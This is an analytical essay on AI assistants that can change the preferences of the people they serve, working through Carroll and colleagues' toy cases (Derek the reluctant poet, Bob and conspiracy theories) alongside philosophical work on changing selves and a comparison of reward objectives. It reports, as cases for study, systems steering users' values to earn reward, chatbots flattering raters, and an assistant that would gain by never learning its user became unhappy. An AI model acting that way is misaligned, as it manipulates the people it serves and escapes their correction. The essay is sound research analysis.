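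Pettigrew (2018) gives a milder case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension payments to charity, although he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Both men bind themselves deliberately. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who does the same. She has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, so when she later asks for fast food, the assistant already has her instructions for that situation.

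Derek gives no such instructions. His initial reward function represents how much he values being a poet, and the assistant treats this as permission to overrule him later. Wanting something very much is different from asking someone to hold you to it, so the case for overruling Derek seems weaker than the case for overruling the nobleman.

Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections that vary in strength, and that even a real commitment may bind less as those connections weaken. On this view, ambitious Derek might have considerable authority over next year and very little over the fortieth year, but the initial reward objective gives him full authority over both.

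A different argument for ambitious Derek is that people should decide how to live their own lives, even if they sometimes choose badly. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014), and Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

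Paul thinks that people facing such a choice can't simply predict how satisfied they will be, because they don't know what the experience will be like or who they will be afterwards, but that they can still choose the experience because they want to find out. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul says that living authentically partly involves discovering what it is like to live with one's choices, and that there is revelation in this even when the choices bring hardship.

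If Derek wants to find out what a poet's life is like, his unhappiness doesn't prove that he chose wrongly. But he presumably learns most of it in the first year or two. The value of discovery might justify encouraging him at the start, but hardly for nine years. Paul also writes about people who make their own decisions, whereas Derek would never have become a poet without the assistant's encouragement, so it is less clear that the result is his own doing. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

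### The case for the man he becomes

Unhappy Derek has to live the life that ambitious Derek wanted, and this consideration matters most to Bykvist (2006) in *Prudence for changing selves*. He asks what someone should do if they know that they will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. He answers that a person's feelings about a life count only while they are leading it, so how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant.

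Bykvist doesn't discuss an assistant like Derek's, but his view implies that the assistant should leave Derek alone. Derek scores each year as a poet at −10 while he is living it, and each ordinary year at 0 while he is living that. The +10 doesn't count, because Derek gives that score to a poet's life only when he isn't a poet.

That verdict depends on scoring an ordinary year at 0, a number that was made up. Ambitious Derek longs for a life he doesn't have, so perhaps an ordinary year feels bad to him too. Suppose he scores it at −12. Ten ordinary years then total −120, while one ordinary year followed by nine years as a poet totals −12 − 90 = −102. Derek would be unhappy either way, but on Bykvist's view he would do slightly better as a poet.

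Pettigrew agrees that a person's feelings about the option they didn't choose don't matter. One of his examples is Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would fall short of the new ones, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Since she will prefer the other option whatever she does, Pettigrew thinks this preference can't help her decide.

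He also describes a choice between two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, though you hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream either way, but the first menu is obviously better. So Derek's regret would not be enough to show that the assistant's plan was bad. If he scored each year as a poet at +20 but thought a year as an accountant would have been +30, he would regret poetry and still have a good life. The objection to the plan is that he scores the life he actually leads at −10.

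It is difficult to turn this into a full account of what is good for someone. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that we risk incoherence if we think both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us. For example, Derek might like being a poet but prefer to be an accountant, even though he would dislike accountancy if he were an accountant. If we go by what he likes in each life, poetry is good for him and accountancy is bad. But if we go by the preference he has as a poet, accountancy is better for him than poetry, so the bad life is better for him than the good one.

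Unhappy Derek also has experience of being a poet, while ambitious Derek may have read a great deal about poets but has never been one. This experience makes unhappy Derek's objection more credible, but it doesn't make him impartial, and he may forget why the work once seemed important.

Legal scholars and philosophers have met a similar difficulty in discussing nudges, ways of steering choices without forbidding anything. A common test is whether the nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, Sunstein and Paul (2024) connect this test with the liberal political tradition because it gives authority to the people choosing. But in *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) say that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.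 They think asking directly about welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the alternatives can be compared.

In 2019, the same two authors had raised a more specific worry, which Pettigrew tries to answer in *Nudging for Changing Selves*. If a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. Bob's approval of conspiracy theories is like this. The system's influence passes the test if he judges it after his conversion, but not if he judges it beforehand.

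Derek's case is the reverse of Bob's, since the assistant's influence passes the test by his earlier judgement but fails it by his later one. His later judgement seems more trustworthy than Bob's. One reason to distrust later approval is that a system may have produced it to earn reward, and Derek's assistant would not have earned reward from his objection. But people can object for bad reasons. The Russian nobleman may later want his land back only because he has become greedy, and his wife would then be right to give that wish little weight.

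### Giving each self a weight

Perhaps neither Derek should decide alone. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self is its chief executive and makes decisions on behalf of all of them. It should use its own beliefs about the world, but for values it should take a weighted average of the past, present and future selves' scores. If Uᵢ is the score that self i gives to an outcome and αᵢ is that self's weight, the outcome is worth

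Σ αᵢUᵢ, where the weights add up to 1.

Ambitious Derek scores the whole plan of constant encouragement at 90, and unhappy Derek scores it at −90. If ambitious Derek's judgement has weight α and unhappy Derek's has weight 1 − α, the plan is worth 90α − 90(1 − α). Doing nothing is worth 0, because Derek then stays ambitious and scores an ordinary life at 0 throughout.

| Weight of ambitious Derek | Weight of unhappy Derek | Value of always encouraging | Best plan |
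|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 27 − 63 = −36 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 45 − 45 = 0 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 54 − 36 = 18 | Always encourage |

Unlike the initial reward objective, this rule depends on how unhappy Derek becomes. If he scores each year as a poet at −30 instead of −10, the assistant should encourage him only if ambitious Derek's weight is above 0.75.

The result also depends on how we count Derek's selves. With one self per year and equal weights, there is one ambitious Derek and nine unhappy ones, so the plan is worth 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 90 = −72. But Pettigrew's rule includes past selves. If Derek had longed to be a poet for fifteen years before he got the assistant, there would be sixteen ambitious selves and nine unhappy ones, and the plan would be worth about 25. The preferences of his youth would then outweigh those of his adult life, which is close to the conclusion Parfit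 expected people to reject.

Pettigrew suggests giving another self more weight if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices, if the two share memories, beliefs and other psychological features, and if they have similar values. The first two reasons seem sensible for Derek. A younger Derek who gave up his weekends to learn the craft might deserve some weight, and unhappy Derek remembers being ambitious Derek, so the two are closely connected.

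Weighting by similarity of values is more troubling when an assistant uses it. In the table, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the plan a value of 18. Suppose unhappy Derek's score falls to −30 a year and, because his values are now further from ambitious Derek's, his weight falls to 0.1. The plan is then worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 270 = 54, so the assistant rates it higher even though it is much worse for the Derek who lives it. Pettigrew gives no formula that implies these exact weights, and he is discussing people who choose for themselves, who may reasonably care less about a possible future self with very different values. An assistant that changes someone's values should not be able to discount their objections because of that change.

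### Adding up satisfaction over a life

Real-time reward might seem to avoid these problems. It adds up the scores a person gives each moment as they live it, on the grounds that each moment belongs to the self living it. By this measure, Derek's total is −90 with constant encouragement and 0 without it. According to Carroll and colleagues, a defender of this view could even say that if Bob's scores are correct, the system should convert him.

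They reply that real-time reward relies on two contested assumptions. The first is that a person's good is a sum over time. This implies that nine years at −10 are as bad as one year at −90, and that a life that starts well and ends in misery is as good as the same years in reverse order. Many people would reject both claims. Carroll and colleagues accept the assumption in all the objectives they study, but point out that a designer can avoid it by scoring the whole history at the end. Someone must then judge Derek's life as a whole, and ambitious Derek and unhappy Derek will disagree about it.

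The second assumption is that the scores of different selves are on the same scale. Pettigrew describes the standard way to measure how much someone values an outcome. Their worst outcome is scored 0 and their best 1, and they choose between having the outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If they are indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome, they value the certain outcome at 0.7. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and −100 and 100 would represent the same preferences equally well.

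Multiplying all of one self's scores by ten, or adding fifteen to each, doesn't change the choices that self would make. But it can change which option has the higher total when the total combines the scores of two selves. If we divide all of believing Bob's scores by ten, he gives 10 to exposure and −10 to inaction. Over H steps, constant exposure is worth −100 + 10(H − 1) = 10H − 110, which is always less than the 10H for inaction. The system now has no reason to convert Bob, however far ahead it plans, even though each version of him has the same preferences as before.

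Derek's total depends on where we set the zero point. If we add fifteen to both of unhappy Derek's scores, he gives 5 to a year as a poet and 15 to an ordinary year, and still prefers an ordinary life by ten points. But nine years as a poet are now worth 45, while doing nothing is still worth 0, because ambitious Derek scores the ordinary years and his scores haven't changed. Real-time reward therefore now favours poetry. Bykvist's view has the same difficulty, since it compares two lives that different selves would lead.

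Pettigrew considers several ways to put the scores on one scale. One, proposed by the economist John Harsanyi, is to ask someone to imagine themselves in each position and say, for example, whether they would rather be ambitious Derek without poetry or unhappy Derek with it. This requires a great deal of empathy, and Paul argues that people can't empathise that much with a possible self if living that self's life would transform them.

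Another proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. If being a poet and not being one are the only two outcomes, ambitious Derek gives 0 to an ordinary year and unhappy Derek gives 0 to a year as a poet. Each self always gets what he likes least, so every plan has a real-time total of 0 and the assistant has no reason to prefer any of them. Pettigrew has a more general objection. Each time someone imagined a new worst outcome, such as a new form of torture, their scores for better outcomes, such as eating a lemon ice cream, would rise, but surely imagining torture doesn't make the ice cream more valuable to them.

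A third method looks for two things that both selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream and lemon sorbet, and uses them to put the selves' values on a common scale. Pettigrew objects that a complete description of an outcome includes everything the person cares about. For Derek, it would always include whether he was a poet, and the two Dereks value that differently. Pettigrew thinks a related method succeeds, so comparison may be possible. But a designer who relies on real-time totals needs such a method, because asking each self for a number doesn't put the numbers on a common scale.

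### When each self can exaggerate

A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's penalty for the first exposure is too small. If he really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have given that exposure a score that reflected all the years he would spend as one. Over ten steps, converting him is worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 and inaction is worth 100, so a first score of −1,000 would make inaction the higher-scoring option.

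Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets natural Bob choose his score to get the result he wants. If that is allowed, believing Bob can do the same and raise his own score for exposure from 100 to 200, which makes conversion worth −1,000 + 9 × 200 = 800 again. Natural Bob then needs a still lower score. They compare this to strategic voting, in which people vote for whatever will produce the result they want rather than for what they honestly prefer.

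Derek's two selves can do the same. Ambitious Derek gains nothing by inflating his +10, because he is never the one scoring a year as a poet while it happens. But he can exaggerate how much he hates an ordinary year.

| What happens | Ambitious Derek's score for an ordinary year | Unhappy Derek's score for a year as a poet | Do nothing | Always encourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0 | −10 | 0 | −90 |
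| Ambitious Derek exaggerates | −50 | −10 | −500 | −140 |
| Unhappy Derek responds | −50 | −100 | −500 | −950 |
| Ambitious Derek responds | −200 | −100 | −2,000 | −1,100 |

The best plan changes in every row, and each Derek can always beat the other's score. A limit on the scores would end the contest without a winner. If no score may fall below −10, both Dereks will report −10. Doing nothing is then worth 10 × (−10) = −100, and always encouraging him is worth the same, −10 − 90 = −100.

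It would also be hard to catch either of them exaggerating. In every row, ambitious Derek prefers poetry and unhappy Derek prefers an ordinary life, so a designer who watched their choices couldn't tell the honest scores from the inflated ones. The designer could detect exaggeration only by comparing the two selves, which they don't yet know how to do.

Real people may not behave this strategically. A future self can't report anything before it exists, and most users don't know how a system will combine their answers. But someone who knows that their assistant adds up scores has a reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues claim only that preventing this would be non-trivial.

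### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

Even honest scores on a common scale might not be enough to tell good influence from bad. Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, has the same scores and transitions as Bob, so any rule based only on these must treat them alike. If Diana starts tired and Bob starts in his natural state, maximising the initial reward objective leads to no influence on either of them. Over three or more steps, maximising the real-time objective converts Bob and gets Diana to exercise.

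Suppose the right answer is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana to exercise, because she is more truly herself when she has energy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a problem that starts by placing the system in one of these two cases at random. A single objective then has to handle both cases, and it will fail in one of them. A designer could write an objective that mentions conspiracy theories by name, but this would work only because the designer had already decided that spreading conspiracy theories is bad and encouraging exercise is good.

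The verdict on Diana is the weak point. Carroll and colleagues adopt it for the sake of argument, but their own view is that nudging her is hard to judge and that leaving her alone is roughly acceptable. Perhaps she has had a terrible week and should be allowed to stay on the sofa. Someone who thinks so can treat the two cases alike without difficulty.

Derek can also be paired with a runner who longs to run whenever she isn't running, hates it whenever she is, and keeps going only while her coach encourages her. If each step is a minute instead of a year, she can have exactly the same scores as Derek. Her coach keeps her running for nine unpleasant minutes, just as Derek's assistant keeps him writing for nine unpleasant years. Many people who disapprove of the assistant would not object to the coach.

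They could point out that the runner loses only a few minutes, that she hired the coach to push her, and that she can tell him to stop. None of this appears in the scores or the transitions. If Derek had hired his assistant to keep him writing, and could have dismissed it at any time but never did, it would be much harder to say that the assistant had wronged him.

In a small example, a designer can choose an objective to suit the story. This is much harder for a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one objective by hand that would work acceptably in all these cases.

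## Other objectives tried on the same case

A designer who doesn't want the assistant to push Derek into poetry could change the rule for whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, including the initial reward objective, and conclude that each one either leads to bad influence in some example or is too cautious to be very useful. The calculations below use the same case, with ten steps of a year each. Ambitious Derek gives each year as a poet +10, unhappy Derek gives it −10, and everything else scores 0.

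### Scoring each year as it comes, or all of them at the end

Under the real-time objective, which scores each year by Derek's preferences at the time, the assistant leaves him alone. Most people would probably welcome this, but it happens only because the man he becomes is hard to please. Suppose the assistant could also talk Derek out of his ambition for good. He would then be mildly content with an ordinary life and score it at 1 a year. Persuading him takes a year, which Derek, still ambitious, scores at −50. Over ten years the plan totals −50 + 9 = −41, which is worse than doing nothing. Over sixty years it totals −50 + 59 = 9, which is better than doing nothing, so the assistant would persuade him.

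Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it, in a world without chance events. If some plan earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any plan can earn without it, then every optimal plan over a long enough horizon changes the person. Any reward lost in bringing about the change is lost only once, so the higher average eventually outweighs it.

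The final reward objective scores every step with the reward function that the person has after the last one. The idea is that people judge best in hindsight. The best plan for Derek is to encourage him at every step but the last, so that his ambition returns at the end and his nine years as a poet score 90. If he stayed unhappy after giving up poetry, every plan that made him a poet would end with a negative total, and the assistant would leave him alone.

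Bob does even worse under this objective. Over a single step, exposing him to conspiracy theories scores 100, because he is a believer by the time he judges it, while inaction scores 10. Under the real-time objective, converting him was worthwhile only over three or more steps, because that objective includes natural Bob's −100, which this one leaves out.

### Scoring by the man he would have been

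The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in. It scores each step by averaging over the reward functions the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities. This helps Bob if he starts as a believer. Without the system, he would be back in his natural state from step 1, so the objective uses his natural reward function to score the other nine steps. The best plan exposes him once more and then leaves him alone, for a total of 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. Under the initial objective, the system would have exposed him ten times.

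This objective does not help Derek. Without the assistant he would certainly have stayed ambitious for all ten years, so the average at every step is just ambitious Derek's score, and constant encouragement is worth 90 again. The objective now uses the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, which in this case are the same as his initial ones. Those preferences come from a life in which he never becomes a poet, so he never finds out that he dislikes being one.

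The result is only slightly better if Derek's ambition would have faded after step 4, leaving him indifferent. Encouragement then earns 10 at each of steps 1 to 4 and 0 after that, a total of 40, so the assistant still makes him a poet. Keeping him one after step 4 doesn't change the total, because the objective scores those steps by the indifferent preferences he would have had and ignores how unhappy he actually is.

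Carroll and colleagues also try a stricter rule, the constrained real-time objective. The system may use only policies that keep the person's preferences exactly on their natural course, and it chooses the one with the most real-time reward. Encouraging Derek at any of the first nine steps would make him unhappy when he would otherwise have been ambitious, so the rule forbids it. The assistant could still put the jug of water on Charlie's desk, because the jug doesn't change his target.

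This protects Derek, but it would also stop the assistant from encouraging a man who would have loved being a poet. In all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list best policies, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing, if showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing. The rule also protects the natural course of someone's preferences when that course is terrible, so a chatbot that kept a lonely man from sliding into despair would break the rule.

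### Looking only one step ahead

A myopic system considers only the reward at the current step. Influence usually brings reward later, so such a system should have less incentive to influence people. In Derek's case, encouragement brings no reward until the following year, so a myopic assistant scores it the same as inaction and may choose either. Carroll and colleagues list constant encouragement as an optimal policy, but when several policies tie, they list the one that seems least desirable.

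Clickbait is a clearer failure for the myopic feed because its reward is immediate, so the feed shows it to any trusting reader. The disillusioned reader prefers news, so the feed shows news next. That restores the reader's trust, and the feed shows clickbait again. Over ten steps the reader's real-time total is 5 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 15, compared with 20 for news throughout.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which picked one video at a time but chose each for its predicted effect on how long the user would watch over the whole session. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records what users do and retrains the predictor on those records, each round improves the policy's long-run results. With accurate enough predictions, this process ends at the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning.

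### Choosing one self as the judge

A designer who trusts one state of mind above the others can score every step with that state's reward function. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged reward objective and write the chosen state as θ*. The assistant leaves Derek alone if the designer privileges unhappy Derek, and makes him a poet if the designer privileges ambitious Derek. The objective works if the designer chooses θ* well, but it doesn't include a method for choosing it.

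Privileging one self also doesn't guarantee that this self will exist. Suppose Derek is already an unhappy poet when he gets the assistant, and the designer thinks that the ambitious Derek of earlier years was the real one. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would become ambitious again within a year. But the ambitious Derek's reward function gives 10 to each year as a poet, so constant encouragement is worth 10 × 10 = 100, while doing nothing is worth only the 10 for the year already under way. The assistant therefore keeps Derek writing, and he never becomes ambitious again.

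The same thing can happen with any θ* if the outcomes that score highest under it change the person's preferences. The initial objective is the case where θ* is θ₀. For example, a designer might set θ* to the trusting reader's reward function because trust seems healthier than disillusionment. The feed would then show clickbait to a reader who was already disillusioned, and the reader would never come to trust it.

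### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of their own that avoids choosing between the selves. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total of a policy π when the reward function R_θ scores every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy could produce. In other words, no self the person could become may judge the policy worse than inaction. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody in it would do better by leaving. It also generalises Pettigrew's suggestion that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

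Suppose a plan makes Derek a poet for k years. Ambitious Derek scores it at 10k and unhappy Derek at −10k, while both score doing nothing at 0. Unhappy Derek therefore vetoes every plan with k > 0, and the assistant does not make Derek a poet.

Doing nothing always passes this test, so the ParetoUD objective adds a second condition. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among the policies that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career, without favouring one over the other.

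The test has the advantage of never comparing one self's scores with another's. Multiplying unhappy Derek's scores by a thousand, or adding fifteen to each, wouldn't change his veto, so neither Derek would gain by exaggerating the size of his scores. But one of them could still cheat by lying about the order of his scores. If the cook claimed that teaching was worse than staying stuck, cooking would be the only career left.

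Selves who would never exist under a plan can also veto it. Suppose again that weekend writing would leave Derek ambitious and that he would then score it at 6 a year, or 54 over nine years. Unhappy Derek, who is sick of poems, would score it at −1 a year, or −9 in total, so the plan fails. He has a veto even though this plan would never produce him, because the assistant could have produced him by doing something else. An assistant that becomes more persuasive may therefore be allowed to do less, because it can produce more selves who might object. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, the ParetoUD policy is to do nothing.

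In the fifth case, the assistant frightens Charlie. Every version of Charlie would rather drink two units of water than one. The anxious Charlie, who aims for three, gives −5 to drinking two, but one unit would leave him even further from his target. Frightening him therefore passes the test, and Carroll and colleagues list it as a best policy, although they find it hard to say whether it is acceptable. No version of Charlie objects to the anxiety, because each reward function scores only how much he drinks, not his state of mind. The harm is visible only if we compare the −1 he gave before the fright with the −5 he gives after it, and the test deliberately avoids such comparisons.

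### What counts as doing nothing

Derek's protection also depends on what the designer counts as inaction, because the test preserves that baseline. Suppose he replaces a human coach with the assistant, and the coach would have kept him writing for all nine years. If inaction means the assistant staying silent, only plans that leave him alone pass. But if it means the life he would have had without the assistant, the baseline is nine years of poetry. Ambitious Derek scores that at 90, so he vetoes every plan with fewer years as a poet, and the assistant must encourage him constantly.

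Researchers who study how social media feeds amplify content have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues report that these researchers usually compare a feed with one that shows the newest posts first, but that some have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. The choice of comparison would often affect whether they concluded that a feed had changed its users, and the objective gives no reason to prefer one.

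| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Derek | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Nine unhappy years | Derek; Bob as a believer |
| Real-time reward | The self living each step | Left alone | Bob, converted over three or more steps |
| Final reward | The self after the last step | Nine unhappy years, then his ambition returns | Bob, converted even over one step |
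| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had under inaction | Nine unhappy years | Derek; the clickbait reader |
| Constrained real-time | The self living each step, if his preferences take their natural course | Left alone | Someone whose natural course is despair |
| Myopic | The present self, for the present step only | A tie, so perhaps nine unhappy years | The clickbait reader |
| Privileged reward | One self the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Derek, if the designer picks ambitious Derek |
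| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each with a veto | Left alone | Weekend writing; Charlie |

### Learning what he wants again every year

All of these plans cover a fixed ten years. The assistant could instead relearn Derek's reward function every year, plan ten years ahead and carry out only the first step of each plan. This produces the same cycle as before, in which Derek is a poet every second year for as long as he keeps the assistant. If his ambition didn't return once he stopped writing, the result would be much better, because he would have only one bad year before the assistant left him alone.

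The cycle can be worse than inaction for both Dereks, even though it looks like a compromise between them. Suppose each move into or out of poetry means finding a new job and a new flat, which both Dereks score at −6. The assistant still makes the same choices, because 84 is better than 0 for ambitious Derek and unhappy Derek prefers losing 6 once to losing 10 every year, so Derek moves ten times in ten years.

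| Plan | Ambitious Derek's total | Unhappy Derek's total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always encourage | 90 − 6 = 84 | −90 − 6 = −96 |
| Learn again every year | 50 − 60 = −10 | −50 − 60 = −110 |

Both versions of Derek rate the cycle below doing nothing and even below constant encouragement. Each year the assistant chose the best plan by Derek's standards at the time, but it never carried one out.

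According to Carroll and colleagues, this procedure is essentially the version of Everitt and colleagues' safeguard that ignores future changes to the reward function. In the grid world, the robot with that version let the user correct it and went on to collect diamonds. An assistant that took future changes into account would have a different fault, because it could gain by making sure it never learned that Derek had become unhappy. Without the moving costs, ambitious Derek scores constant encouragement at 90 and the cycle at 50, so the gain at step 0 would be 40 points.

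Repeated planning can also undo the help that the natural-shifts objective gave Bob. If he is a believer, the best plan is to expose him to conspiracy theories once more and then stop. The exposure keeps him a believer, so the system reaches the same plan each time it replans and never stops exposing him.

### Whether uncertainty would help

One response is that the assistant is too certain about the person's reward function. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant both try to maximise that function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to learn about it from what the person says and does, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

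Asking Derek how he feels can help if his later feelings count and the assistant doesn't know what they will be. Suppose there is an even chance that he will love being a poet, at +20 a year, or dislike it, at −10. Under the real-time objective, always encouraging him has an expected total of ½ × 180 − ½ × 90 = 45. Encouraging him once, asking how he feels and stopping if he is unhappy has an expected total of ½ × 180 − ½ × 10 = 85. The assistant has a good reason to ask under this objective, but still has none under the initial objective.

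Uncertainty is less useful if the assistant assumes that Derek's reward function never changes. Suppose it starts out considering +10 and −10 equally likely as the reward for a year as a poet, and expects each of his statements to have a 90% chance of being right. When ambitious Derek says that he wants to be a poet, the probability of +10 rises to 90%. The expected score of a year as a poet is then 8, so the assistant encourages him. A year later he says that he hates it, and the probability falls back to 50%. If he leaves poetry and then says he wants to return, the probability rises to 90% again. The assistant treats some of Derek's statements as mistakes, even though each was true when he made it.

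A better model would allow for the possibility that Derek had changed. With enough evidence, the assistant would then know that Derek wants to be a poet until he becomes one, which is what Carroll and colleagues assumed it knew from the start. Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to find out how Derek will judge each life, but it doesn't determine which of his judgements to follow. Asking him questions can also influence him. For example, a user may change their order if a cooking assistant asks whether they really want something so unhealthy.

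### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to separate changes that should count from those that shouldn't. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral decisions shifted from one session to the next. In two of its groups, people's later decisions depended on fewer of the facts they had been given. They may have stopped deliberating over all the information, in which case a designer may want to ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later decisions are the better guide. The paper argues that a designer can't decide whether to ignore the change without knowing what caused it.

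That advice is sensible for a system that only observes people, but it can go badly wrong for one that changes them. Suppose Derek dislikes being a poet because he has learnt what the life is like. The change is legitimate, so his new scores count and the assistant stops. Now suppose he dislikes it because the assistant's constant encouragement has worn him out. This change seems illegitimate, so the designer keeps using ambitious Derek's scores, and the assistant keeps wearing him out. A designer who thinks a change is illegitimate should stop the system from causing it, and ignoring the person's new scores doesn't do that.

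*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests updating the system's model of the user quickly. It notes that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person's future selves, and says fast updates should prevent some of the lock-in. In Derek's case, the fastest possible updating is the yearly re-learning that sends him in and out of poetry. Slower updating only delays this. Suppose the assistant's estimate of his score for a year as a poet starts at 10 and moves a quarter of the way towards his current score each year, and the assistant encourages him whenever the estimate is above 0. The estimate falls from 10 to 5, then 1.25, then about −1.6, so his first spell as a poet lasts three years. After that he is a poet every second year. He is unhappy for six years out of ten, compared with five under instant updating and nine under no updating.

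Of the recent proposals, Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences probably handles Derek's case best. Suppose the designer measures a shift by the change in how likely Derek would be to accept a year as a poet. He would certainly accept while ambitious and certainly refuse once unhappy, so the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a year, and any yearly limit below 1 forbids the encouragement. If he came to love the life instead, he would accept both before and after, so the measured shift would be 0 and the assistant could encourage him. The constrained real-time objective would have forbidden the encouragement in both cases.

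However, whether Derek counts as changed depends on what he is asked. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and say it is unclear which layer should have authority. Unhappy Derek might refuse another year of poetry but still say he wanted to be a poet if someone asked what he wanted to do with his life. By that measure he hasn't changed, and the assistant could keep him writing. The limit also allows slow harm. With a yearly limit of 0.1 and a total budget of 0.5, an assistant could wear away half of his enthusiasm over five years. The limit would also make it hard to help a man who is afraid of water learn to love swimming, because he would go from refusing every trip to the pool to accepting them all.

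## What trained systems show

Carroll and colleagues invented Derek, Charlie and Bob, and calculated what their assistants would do. Whether trained systems do anything similar depends on what their training rewards. Some training methods come close to maximising a person's initial reward function, though few designers would describe them that way.

### Which methods resemble the initial reward objective

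The closest match to maximising a person's initial reward function is a two-phase method that Leike and colleagues described in 2018. The designer first fits a reward function to the person's feedback, then uses reinforcement learning to train a system to maximise that function, which stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to the initial reward objective if the feedback records what the person wants before the system has affected them and training adds up reward over long interactions. For example, a designer might interview the user of a therapy chatbot, build a reward function from his answers and train the chatbot on simulated conversations that last many turns.

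The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is a less clear example of maximising a person's initial reward function. Raters compare finished replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If each turn of a conversation counts as a step, the objective is myopic, because the system maximises only the reward for its next reply. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, the horizon is the whole reply. The objective is then closer to the final reward objective, because the rater scores the reply after reading to the end.

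Carroll and colleagues suggest that this second reading may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot can earn a better score by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This gives it an incentive to influence the rater, but the rater is often not the person who will use the chatbot.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks fit the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

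| Training method | When the person gives the score | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the person wants, then train over long interactions | Before the interaction | Initial reward |
| Add up a recommender's clicks over a long period | At each step | Real-time reward |
| Add up a user's ratings of every reply in a conversation | At each step | Real-time reward |
| Use one rating for a whole conversation | After the last step | Final reward |
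| Have raters compare single replies | After each reply | Myopic or final reward |

These matches are loose. Carroll and colleagues assume, among other things, that the system's observations reveal the person's cognitive state, and that people in the same cognitive state would change in the same ways. In practice, designers pool feedback from many people at different times, so the learned function may not match what any one of them wants. Carroll and colleagues compare a fixed mixture of this kind to the privileged reward objective, with a θ* that perhaps nobody could ever reach. Some outcomes that change the user can still rank highest under the mixture, so pooling doesn't remove the problem. But because of pooling, few existing systems maximise the initial reward of the person they serve.

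### Long conversations with simulated users

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described training chatbots over long horizons on a fixed learned reward as a plausible setup. Researchers now train chatbots over whole conversations, often with another language model playing the user. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) explains that researchers simulate users because experiments with real users, though they give the most natural conversations, are hard to scale up or repeat.

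*MIMESIS* (2026), for example, first trains a simulated user and then freezes it, so that it stops learning. The assistant then has several complete conversations with it about the same task, and each conversation earns a reward for how well the task went. Training makes a reply more likely if it came from a conversation that scored above the group's average. If four conversations score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the replies in the first and last become more likely. *MIMESIS* also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies.

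These systems are therefore trained with the second phase of the two-phase method, which uses long interactions and a reward that doesn't depend on how the user changes, but the first phase is largely missing. *MIMESIS* rewards success at a task, and *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* rewards accurate answers and abstaining when appropriate. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) keeps the task and its reward fixed while hiding from the assistant part of what the simulated user says. None of these rewards is based on asking a particular person how they would like the next ten years to go.

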